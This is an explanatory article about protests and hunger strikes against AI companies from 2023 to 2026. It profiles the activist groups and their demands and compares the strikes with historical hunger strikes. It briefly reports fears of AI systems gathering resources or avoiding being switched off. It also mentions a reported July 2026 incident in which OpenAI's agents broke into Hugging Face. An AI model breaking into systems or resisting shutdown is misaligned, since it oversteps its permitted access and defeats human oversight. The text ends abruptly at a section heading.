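# Hunger strikes, blockades and other protests aimed at AI companies

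## Who protests against AI companies, and what they want

Since 2023, small groups of activists have protested at the offices of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Most of the larger protests have taken place in San Francisco and London. The activists have marched, held vigils, gone on hunger strike, blocked doors and interrupted conferences. Most of them want the companies to stop making AI more capable, at least for a time. They disagree about how long the stop should last, who should order it, and whether protesters may break the law to achieve it.

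### What the protesters fear

The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and what they may become. OpenAI and several of its rivals are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, would be far more capable than people in almost every field. Protesters doubt that anyone could control such a system. Its makers would have to give it the right aims, and nobody has a reliable way of doing that or of checking the result. If its aims were slightly wrong and it could outplan the people trying to correct it, it might do enormous damage in pursuing those aims. Morgan (2026), who spent time with San Francisco's protesters, illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that is told to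 make as many paperclips as possible and wipes out humanity in the process.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all targets of the protests, signed a statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

By late 2026 many protesters were focusing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told AFP that this could compress decades of AI research into months and lead to very dangerous systems by the end of 2027 (Boursorama, *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés*, 2026). Anthropic says on its website that self-improvement is avoidable but warns that it could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as quoted in KQED's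 *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* summarises the usual argument for continuing, which is that if one laboratory or country gives up the method, another will use it, possibly one with a worse record on human rights.

Many people on the marches have other concerns. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an account of a London march in February 2026, describes illustrators who said AI was copying their work, marchers worried about the water data centres use, and a speaker on autonomous weapons. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser in her sixties, told Morgan the root of the problem was corporations running the world. Complaints at a New York rally in November 2026 included surveillance cameras and AI's ties to immigration enforcement,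 according to a Guardian report that UA.News relayed in *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. Data centres also have opponents who have never marched on an AI company. In an October 2026 report that Formosa Deportiva republished, Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, said its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000.

### The groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the main protest groups. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Its name comes from an open letter published that March, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI started with volunteers and has been a registered foundation since February 2024. By October 2026 it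 had branches in 17 countries. Formosa Deportiva reported 681 new volunteers in the week of Coxon's warning, compared with about 100 per week earlier that summer. PauseAI demands a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It does not object to the use of existing AI, and its own volunteers use models to translate its website.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation, with its own leadership and approach. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild-animal welfare, runs it from Berkeley. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore (2024) wrote that the group had funds only until the end of that year. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a later grant of $200,000. On the other side, a network of political funds launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support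 pro-AI candidates, and its backers included OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law nonviolently, which PauseAI forbids. Neither now belongs to Stop AI, and by April 2026 five co-leaders ran it. The group makes the most sweeping demand of all, that governments permanently ban and destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. As a first step, governments would destroy any neural network whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the figure for GPT-4. The limit would later fall to 10^12 operations, which the proposal compares to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. This compares a total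 number of operations with a speed. At the 80 trillion operations per second that the proposal gives for Watson, the machine would have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second, so the lower limit, read literally, would outlaw nearly every neural network in commercial use.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, founded Stop the AI Race after going on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025. Its demands have changed with the occasion. In March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked the heads of the major laboratories to promise to pause if the others did too. That September, in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) called on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency". By November, the group wanted a treaty between the United States and China.

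Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, launched the British group Pull the Plug in January 2026. It has about 300 members, most between 20 and 40, and its organisers say it has the backing of an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry. Pull the Plug mainly demands legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how companies may develop AI. An assembly could vote for a pause in AI development or for something much milder.

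Other organisations have narrower aims. QuitGPT asks people to give up ChatGPT. Evitable, which David Krueger of the University of Montreal launched in 2025, wants to inform and organise the public about large-scale risks from AI, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Ban RSI, whose activists appeared outside Anthropic in November 2026, wants a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement.

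### A pause, a conditional pause and a ban

These demands are easy to confuse, but a company could grant one and refuse the rest. PauseAI wants to pause all frontier development until developers can do it safely, and it treats safety as a problem that somebody might solve. Stop AI denies that it can be solved, arguing that no experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever. It wants a new American agency whose members must already believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Better safety research would therefore bring the end of PauseAI's pause closer, but it would not change Stop AI's demand for a ban.

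A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major developer credibly does the same. A chief executive can make this promise easily, because the company can carry on as before until all its rivals agree. A ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit one method of developing AI without affecting current chatbots. Some protesters combine several demands. Elliot Callender, who stopped eating outside Anthropic in November 2026, asked the company to give up self-improvement, stop training and developing AI, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*).

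### How a protest can reach a company

Direct action means acting on a target oneself, through presence, refusal or obstruction, instead of asking officials to act. It can be lawful, as a hunger strike on a public pavement usually is. Civil disobedience means openly and nonviolently breaking a law to make a political point, usually accepting arrest, as Stop AI's members do when they block OpenAI's doors. Journalists often use "direct action" only for disruptive protest, so they may write that PauseAI rejects direct action even though its members stand outside the same offices with placards.

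Protests of any kind might change what a company does in four main ways, and the simplest is by appealing to its leaders' consciences. Executives who have said in public that AI might kill everyone have to walk past a person who is going hungry because he believes them. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender, aged 22, was on his tenth day without food on 2 December. This appeal can fail because an executive can share the fear and still refuse to stop alone. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who was at a San Francisco rally in November 2026, told AFP that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States does, China takes it. He concluded that only a treaty would work, according to the AFP dispatch published in Greek as Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026).

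Employees have more room to act on their own, because frontier models depend on a fairly small number of specialists, who can refuse a task, resign or speak out. Coxon's resignation in September made news around the world, and two months later he addressed protesters outside his old office. It is less clear whether protests lead to resignations. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Krueger doubted that the rally would sway Anthropic's staff, some of whom he said had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Employees also have a financial reason to stay. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, while the company's stock-market debut made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires.

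Customers and investors can withhold money, or a company may fear that they will. In the Tom's Hardware report, Callender said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to go forty days or more. Protesters disagree about using financial pressure. QuitGPT depends on it, but Coxon told AFP that ordinary users should keep using chatbots, and he said of Anthropic's investors that it "literally doesn't matter whether they invest". Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share offering, so the protests outside had not deterred many buyers.

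Some protesters try to influence government by winning public support. Coxon believes that only political action will slow the companies. Writing for PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes argue that a broad civic movement would make attempts to govern AI more likely to succeed. The national "Freeze AI Now" protest of October 2026 asked Congress for regulation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Stop AI also addresses its demands to governments, although it uses blockades. It hopes to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, which would be roughly twelve million people in the United States. It takes this threshold from research on movements that overthrew governments.

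### The main actions, 2023 to December 2026

Turnout has been far below that. In October 2023 PauseAI and its collaborators called protests in seven places in six countries, which their announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, presented as a record. Protests in London have since grown from a few dozen people in the summer of 2025 to about 300 in February 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds there in late November 2026.

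Turnout in San Francisco shows no such steady rise. For the march of 21 March 2026, Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports nearly 200 people, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) reported hundreds in July. The two main November rallies drew about 150 and just over 100.

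| Date | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Meindertsma founds PauseAI, whose first protest is outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels | Goldman |
| 21 October 2023 | PauseAI and collaborators call protests in six countries | *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* |
| February 2025 | Stop AI blocks OpenAI's doors; police arrest three | Transformer |
| 1 September 2025 | Reichstadter begins a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic; Trazzi starts his own at Google DeepMind days later | Morgan |
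| November 2025 | A public defender's investigator serves OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage | Morgan |
| Late 2025 | Stop AI holds a vigil at San Francisco City Hall | Morgan |
| Late February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march past AI companies' offices in London | Transformer |
| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Futurism |
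| 11 July 2026 | Hundreds march from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco | Hunter |
| August 2026 | Kaufmyn goes to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance | Formosa Deportiva |
| September 2026 | PauseAI protests in Paris, London and Berlin; a Pull the Plug member interrupts a London AI conference | Formosa Deportiva |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race calls a march to demand that San Francisco declare an AI emergency | Trazzi |
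| Around the start of October 2026 | Pull the Plug disrupts a London technology dinner | Formosa Deportiva |
| October 2026 | "Freeze AI Now" protesters rally at OpenAI and elsewhere in the United States | KQED |
| 14 November 2026 | About 150 people outside OpenAI call for a treaty between the United States and China | Zougla |
| 19 November 2026 | Protesters rally at Anthropic on the day of its stock-market debut; Stop AI blocks the entrance and police arrest about four | IBTimes UK |
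| 23 November 2026 | Callender begins a hunger strike outside Anthropic, and is still fasting on 2 December | Davis, Pho |
| Late November 2026 | Hundreds march in London with PauseAI's British branch | Yeni Şafak |

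## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

### Guido Reichstadter at Anthropic

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old father of two who used to own a jewellery business in Florida, stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) reports that he put a 20-year career on hold and moved to the city in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. In April 2022 he fasted for 14 days, less than half as long as his later fast outside Anthropic, to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. When the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, according to Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike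 Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters*. Before the hunger strike, police had also arrested him during Stop AI's protests at OpenAI.

The hunger striker outside Anthropic ate his last meal before the strike on the evening of 31 August. The next day he set up a folding chair and an A-frame sign outside the company's Howard Street offices. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes, but no calories. He also gave the lobby's security guard a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking for a meeting about the dangers of AI. He told The San Francisco Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him.

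Two days after setting up, he published a statement on X and on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated AI risk. "We are in an emergency," he wrote. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." He had earlier asked Miami's mayor to recognise an emergency too, but this time he addressed a private company, including its ordinary employees.

He spent much of the strike sitting on the pavement and talking to whoever stopped, and he kept count of the days on a blackboard. By the eighth day he was hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat, and drinking a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him, according to a local news story excerpted in Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. That day was a Tuesday, so the date was 9 September, which would be the ninth day if the Monday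 he set up his chair were counted as the first. Accounts of this strike often differ by a day because some reporters evidently counted only completed days without food, while others included the first day.

On Friday 12 September Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, sat with Reichstadter and said she might start a fast of her own. She had met him about three months earlier at a protest at Travis Air Force Base against the Trump administration's immigration policies, and had not worried about AI before that. Her concerns were broader than his and included jobs, data privacy and the energy that data centres use.

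Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, according to both UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) and Davis. That puts the end of the fast at 30 September or 1 October, depending on how the days are counted. In his closing statement he blamed governments as well as the industry, describing a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" that flourished under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments". A month earlier he had appealed to the consciences of Anthropic's staff.

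### Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet at Google DeepMind

Michaël Trazzi, then 29, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square, London, on Friday 5 September 2025. His placard read "Google stop the AI race". In his opening post he said he was there to support Reichstadter. Remmelt (2025) copied the post to LessWrong the next day under the title *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, said this might "become a trend", and asked anyone thinking of joining to take vitamins and electrolytes.

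Trazzi had studied in Paris and worked in AI for three years, mainly on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), before turning to films and interviews. On the third day of his hunger strike, Denys Sheremet arrived from Amsterdam to join him. Sheremet joked in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025) that London had been "a bit quicker" to reach than San Francisco. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis because he had decided that "the main problem is not technical" but that companies were trying to build human-level systems as fast as they could. He had since co-founded a campaign group called Together Against AI.

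Waite met them on Trazzi's fourth day, as they sat in camping chairs facing the DeepMind lobby. Trazzi said he was hungry and somewhat tired, and that even climbing stairs wore him out, but that people's support was giving him energy.

Trazzi ended his strike soon afterward. He said in a post on X that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues," he wrote. The San Francisco Standard says he posted this on a Thursday, which would be 11 September. Trazzi had counted 9 September as day five, so this was day seven. If he posted on Thursday evening California time, it was already Friday in London, so the fast may have run into an eighth day. Waite's article can suggest a later end date because it came out on 11 September and describes him as still fasting, but it is based on the 8 September interview.

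Reichstadter was expecting a call from Trazzi at about the time he learned that Trazzi had ended his hunger strike. On the Saturday he spoke by video to Sheremet instead, while journalists from the Standard listened. Reichstadter had been on hunger strike for nearly two weeks and Sheremet for six days, so Reichstadter advised him on what to take and when. He then told Sheremet the story of Sodom, in which Abraham bargains with God to spare the city if it contains ten righteous people, and proposed to find out whether Anthropic had ten "people of integrity".

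Sheremet carried on alone in London and stopped after 16 days. If he began on 7 September, his last day was about 22 September, roughly a week before Reichstadter's.

### What each of them asked for

Trazzi took much of his opening statement from Reichstadter's, in places word for word. Both statements addressed "management, directors and employees" and said that experts were warning about a race to ever more powerful general AI, and that this race endangered readers and their loved ones. The two men made different demands of the companies.

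Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to act whatever its competitors did. He called on its people to "immediately stop their reckless actions which are harming our society", to repair the harm already done, to do all they could to end the race, and to make sure the public knew of the danger. He summarized this for the Standard as three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the worldwide race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives.

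Trazzi left out the passages about present harm and repair. He urged DeepMind's staff to do everything in their power to stop the race, then asked "more concretely" for a conditional pause. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company "will halt the development of frontier AI models" if all its major rivals agreed to do the same.

The wording of the demand changed slightly during the strike. In an open letter to Hassabis, published around his fifth day, Trazzi asked him to say that DeepMind "would agree to halt" if the other major companies "in the West and China" did the same. Naming China made clear that a deal among a few American and British firms would not trigger the promise. It also made the promise safer for Hassabis to give, since the condition was harder to meet. Trazzi told Waite that many people had misread the demand as a call to stop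 AI development the next day. He meant it as a first step towards a coordinated halt, ideally one enforced by an international agreement. He had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

Some coverage missed this difference. The Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", was asking for a halt if other companies also paused, but Reichstadter's statement contains no such condition. The two men's immediate demands were more alike, since a company could have met either one even if it thought their larger aims impossible. Reichstadter had promised to continue until he got a meeting, which Amodei could have granted in an afternoon without committing Anthropic to anything. Trazzi wanted a one-sentence public statement.

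### How employees, passers-by and the companies responded

The San Francisco Standard reported in mid-September that Anthropic had not publicly responded to Reichstadter, and UnHerd wrote the following February that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded to the protests at all. The Standard summarises Anthropic's general position as emphasising safety research alongside its commercial products. This partly addresses the charge of recklessness, but it does not answer Reichstadter's question about Amodei's right to take the risk.

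There may have been some private contact in London. Trazzi wrote on X that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the open letter. Trazzi added, "We can assume he's now read it," so that part was a guess.

The best evidence about employees comes from Waite, who watched them from the pavement. Several researchers from DeepMind and the nearby Meta offices had stopped to talk since the strike began, but many more walked past with their eyes on the ground. During the interview, a part-time researcher came out to ask what the protest was about because he thought the discussion was important. He said he was curious about people's opinions but did not say that he shared the strikers' views. Adil, a 28-year-old student who had organised protests in Pakistan, told Waite that he passed Google every day and had never seen anybody protest there, least of all a technology worker. He found the strike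 "really shocking and interesting".

In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which introduces his 22-minute documentary about the strike, Trazzi later wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". Conversations of the kind Waite saw could have been the start of such support, but they could equally have been ordinary politeness towards the two hunger strikers. Trazzi did not say in the introduction how many employees supported him or what they did.

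### The press coverage

For a protest by three people, the strikes drew a lot of attention from journalists. UnHerd names Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered them, and Trazzi adds The Telegraph and Sky News. The Telegraph's headline was "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google", according to ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025), a blog post that quotes the article. Underneath this unflattering headline the reporter, Matthew Field, noted that technology leaders, Hassabis among them, had themselves repeatedly said that powerful AI might endanger people. Sheremet was making the same point outside the building. He told Waite that Hassabis had said everyone might die from what DeepMind was developing, and that a person who says such a thing should act accordingly. (Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction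 risk, whose wording is more guarded than Sheremet's paraphrase.)

At least one sympathetic article blurred the strikers' argument. On the third day of Reichstadter's strike, Wilkins quoted his statement at length in Futurism, then reported that some scholars thought AGI was probably decades away, if it would ever arrive. They saw talk of a "race to AGI" as a sales campaign that large companies use to keep investors interested, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. If they are right, Reichstadter's hunger strike was helping to advertise the race he opposed. Wilkins gave most of the rest of the article to Kim Crawley, the founder of a separate group called StopGenAI, who objects that generative AI will let employers stop paying people to think. Readers might have thought that Reichstadter was fasting about jobs.

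In a March 2026 article about a march to Anthropic's offices, Futurism called the hunger strike "daring" and said it had failed to pause the development of Claude.

### Elliot Callender's strike against self-improvement

The next hunger strike began fourteen months after the first, also outside Anthropic. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters stood outside its offices with signs that read "Ban RSI" and "RSI - Really stupid idea", referring to recursive self-improvement. Africanews' *US* (2026) reports that they wanted strict government regulation and public accountability, and that they chanted for AI to be built "at a human pace". Four days later Elliot Callender, who had demonstrated at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months, began his hunger strike there. On the eighth day, a photographer for the news site Mission Local took his picture with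 a sign that read "Stop doing really stupid idea".

Reichstadter had warned about where a race might lead, whereas Callender could point to a particular practice and to Anthropic's own account of it. In June 2026, Anthropic had said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, although people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. It had also acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control. Davis reports that Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering, filed in November, that its technology had crossed a threshold that called for precautions against self-improvement. Prominent supporters of faster AI development responded with a public statement accusing the company of being disingenuous about safety. Anthropic therefore faced complaints that it was exaggerating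 the danger while Callender was on hunger strike because he believed the danger was real.

Callender's demands are also more elaborate than those of 2025. He published eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). News reports that list the conditions together give the false impression that Anthropic must accept all eight.

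Two of the conditions depend on Anthropic alone. The company could stop its AI work and spend most of its money on lobbying for a treaty, or it could label all its products with a warning headed "AI might kill everyone". The warning would have to explain how long researchers have discussed the risk of human extinction and describe instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid being switched off. It would also have to mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TechSpot observes that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity. Callender was in effect asking it to tell its users too. The label would cost far less than the first option, but it would still require Anthropic to put an alarming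 notice, citing a competitor's accident, on everything it sells.

Governments could also end the fast by ratifying a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training, or by using California or federal executive powers to stop AI self-improvement within the United States. Callender would also leave under four conditions that did not depend on persuading anyone: if he found a better use for his time, such as work on enhancing human cognition; if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions; if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours; or if his health fell below limits he had set in advance. Reichstadter had announced no such health limits in September 2025, and Trazzi stopped only after fainting.

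Callender has also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and ask for a special legislative session on AI self-improvement. Newsom was already considering a special session on AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, a post on a widely read blog that supports the idea. But the governor's recommendations included the measure closest to Callender's cause, a cap on the speed of automated AI research, only as a vague possibility for later. A session might therefore not address self-improvement.

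A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, the fourth day, several supporters sat with him around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. Callender has said he will take the same demand to OpenAI next.

The evidence of how Anthropic's employees viewed Callender is weaker than the evidence from London. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), relaying another news site, reports that he talked to several employees and to people he took to be connected with the investment firm a16z, and that he described them as sympathetic. The same article says he was avoiding a protest of more than 40 days to spare Anthropic bad publicity. Tom's Hardware quotes him publicly saying nearly the opposite, that the bad publicity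 of a 40-day fast is his means of pressure. Since the InternetUA article reversed that statement, it may also have distorted his account of these conversations. Even if it did not, the sympathy is Callender's own impression of strangers who stopped to talk.

The dates are more certain than in 2025, because he posted daily updates from 23 November and later reports match that count, with day four on 26 November and day eight on 30 November. A few articles published on 27 and 28 November put him on his third day because they relied on older posts. He was still fasting when Pho reported on him on 2 December. By then he had fasted longer than Trazzi but only a third as long as Reichstadter, and none of the conditions that Anthropic or a government could meet had been met.

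## How a hunger strike is supposed to work, and the dispute over these ones

By early December 2026, nobody who had fasted outside Anthropic or Google DeepMind had got what they asked for from either company. Prisoners who refused food for other causes have sometimes won a great deal within days. A hunger strike needs certain conditions to put pressure on anyone, which partly explains the difference.

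### The steps from fasting to a concession

In theory, the striker's suffering, which grows every day, convinces onlookers that the striker is sincere, since few people would go hungry for a cause they did not believe in. The onlookers then blame the target for letting the suffering continue, and the target concedes something to end it. Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, an entry in a handbook for activists, gives a blunt version in which the authorities "have to choose between letting you die, and letting you go".

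Each step can fail. A hunger strike puts growing pressure on its target only if the target doesn't know when it will end. Denys Sheremet reportedly said he would fast for one to three weeks, so DeepMind could wait. Fasting is good evidence that the striker is sincere, but no evidence that the striker's belief is true. Onlookers have to hear about the strike, agree that the target is doing something wrong and hold it responsible for the striker's condition, and the target has to need their good opinion. Even then, the target must be able to grant the demand and must expect the blame to do it more harm than granting the demand would.

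In the University of Oxford's *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, the sociologist Michael Biggs treats a hunger strike as a sequence of decisions in which either side can back down. He says that one side did in the vast majority of cases. He estimates that at least 10,000 Irish republicans went on hunger strike in that period, of whom six died. The outcome therefore depends largely on what each side believes about the other's resolve. Biggs suggests that hunger strikes make less sense when a government is already executing prisoners, partly because it has shown that it does not mind prisoners dying and so will not fall for a bluff.

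### Why a prison is more exposed than a company

A prison is responsible for a starving prisoner because it holds him in custody and controls his food and medical care. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) reports that the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that force-feeding to save a life is compatible with the state's duty to protect life. But force-feeding can itself cause a scandal. British authorities force-fed suffragettes in 1910 to avoid the spectacle of a death, and this made the women more famous, according to History News Network (2006). The political scientist Gene Sharp used the term "political jiu-jitsu" for this effect, in which a stronger opponent's harshness turns onlookers against it.

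In 1913 Parliament got around the problem by passing the "Cat and Mouse" Act, which allowed the government to release starving prisoners and arrest them again once they had recovered. A released suffragette could keep refusing food, but she was no longer in the government's custody.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were in that comfortable position from the start. A striker outside their offices can go home at any time, and the company has no duty to provide medical care. It can ignore him, talk to him or ask the police to move him, and only involving the police risks the kind of scene that helped the suffragettes.

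The grievance is also harder to judge. Prisoners often strike over their treatment, such as solitary confinement or bad medical care, which newspaper readers can judge quickly. Guido Reichstadter fasted because he believed Anthropic was endangering everyone on Earth, so readers have to accept a disputed prediction about technology before they blame Anthropic for his hunger.

Fasting against someone who is not a jailer has an old precedent. In early Ireland, people with a grievance fasted on a lord's doorstep to shame him into acting, and in India a similar custom called dharna helped creditors collect debts. Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) explains that under the Irish custom, the debtor was responsible if the person fasting died. Custom therefore settled in advance who was to blame, as custody does in a prison, but nothing comparable does so for a hunger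 strike on Howard Street.

Hunger strikers have confronted private employers too. *Hunger Strikers and Injustice* describes strikers as small and isolated before the "all-powerful machine" of an institution or a private enterprise, and says some are demanding the right to be recognised as people to talk to. Reichstadter made a similar demand when he asked to meet Dario Amodei. But he had never worked for Anthropic, so he lacked the claim that the public already understands an employee starving outside a factory to have on the employer.

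### What the historical record shows

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) compared hunger strikes around the world from 1906 to 2004, using data from the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. It found that strikes were typically small and brief, and were "relatively successful tactics against the state". According to a later summary of the results, 75.5% of the strikes had positive outcomes. About 32% took place in prison, where the success rate was 48.6%.

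If those percentages all refer to the same set of strikes, about 88% of the strikes outside prison succeeded. That seems to count against the argument that custody gives strikers their leverage, but newspaper coverage may inflate the figure. An international newspaper is more likely to report a strike that ends in a settlement than a lone protester who gives up after a week, so the count may leave out failures outside prison. Prisoners may also ask for things that governments especially dislike granting, such as release. The paper's conclusion concerns strikes against the state, so the 88% figure does not give the odds for a stranger on hunger strike outside a company.

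The rate also depends on what counts as success. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *California inmates hunger strike to improve prison conditions, 2013* gives that strike 2 out of 10 points, with 0 out of 6 for achieving its demands, 1 out of 1 for survival and 1 out of 3 for growth. A researcher who looked only at the demands would record a complete failure. On the same scale, the London strike would score nothing for its demand but might earn points for growth, because Sheremet joined it.

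Hagesæter's master's thesis at the University of Bergen, *Achieving justice by starvation* (2014), sorts hunger strikes reported in the media into four outcomes: concession, surrender, death and forced end. It then uses a statistical model to estimate how the political setting affects the likelihood of each. Coalition governments were more willing to concede, and strikers had slightly better chances in non-democracies than in democracies. Governments also learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Reichstadter's fast would presumably count as a surrender, since he stopped without getting his meeting, though that label doesn't account for any publicity he gained.

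### Mountjoy in 1920 and Northern Ireland in 1981

The Irish republicans' greatest successes followed a death. In 1917 the authorities at Mountjoy Jail in Dublin force-fed forty hunger strikers, and one of them, Thomas Ashe, died as a result. Over the next two and a half years hundreds more prisoners refused food, and almost all won concessions, often their release, according to Connell in the magazine History Ireland. (Connell counts at least seven deaths from hunger strikes between 1913 and 1922. Whether the true figure is six or seven, deaths were rare.)

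In April 1920 the government gave in to a new hunger strike at Mountjoy, freeing 90 prisoners between 14 and 16 April. Officials bungled the releases, letting out 31 convicts alongside people who were still awaiting trial, and most of those freed refused to make any promises about their conduct. According to Century Ireland, celebrations across the country infuriated parts of the crown forces, and in Miltown Malbay, County Clare, a patrol of soldiers and police fired on a celebrating crowd and killed three men. The strikers' victory also encouraged others to copy them. The next month more than 200 internees went on hunger strike at Wormwood Scrubs prison in London, and again the authorities decided not to let anyone starve.

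Every step of the theory held at Mountjoy. The government had custody of the strikers, and Ashe's death had shown that force-feeding could kill. Large crowds supported the prisoners. The government could end the strike at once by releasing them, and RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, says the authorities sometimes gave in completely because they did not want to create martyrs.

The 1981 strike in Northern Ireland had many of the same advantages. Bobby Sands and the other republican prisoners were in British custody, and they staggered their start dates, which prolonged the pressure. Their demands were also fairly simple. Padraig O'Malley, who has studied the strike, explained on The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Understanding Hunger Strikes* (2013) that they wanted to wear their own clothes and be classed as prisoners of war instead of common criminals. After ten men had died, the strikers called off the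 fast without winning concessions, although according to some accounts partial concessions followed.

So being in the government's custody was not enough for the strikers to win. Sympathy abroad and anger among Irish nationalists evidently mattered less to the British government than refusing to treat the prisoners as soldiers. The government did face blame, but too little came from people it felt it had to satisfy.

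O'Malley still calls the 1981 strike a "success" because it attracted worldwide attention. Waging Nonviolence reports that foreign media became more supportive and that recruitment to the Irish Republican Army, the main republican armed group, rose after the deaths. A strike can therefore strengthen the movement behind it even if it fails to move its target. In 1981 that movement was armed, so people who want AI protest to stay peaceful have little reason to want the same result.

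A narrow demand seems to help. In March 2021 the imprisoned Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny went on hunger strike to demand treatment by his own doctors. Protests spread across Russia and police arrested around 1,500 people, according to The Conversation's *Inmates' hunger strikes take powerful stands against injustice*. After 24 days the authorities let his doctors treat him, and he ended the strike. They could grant this demand without releasing him or making political changes.

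### The medical dangers and the doctors' rules

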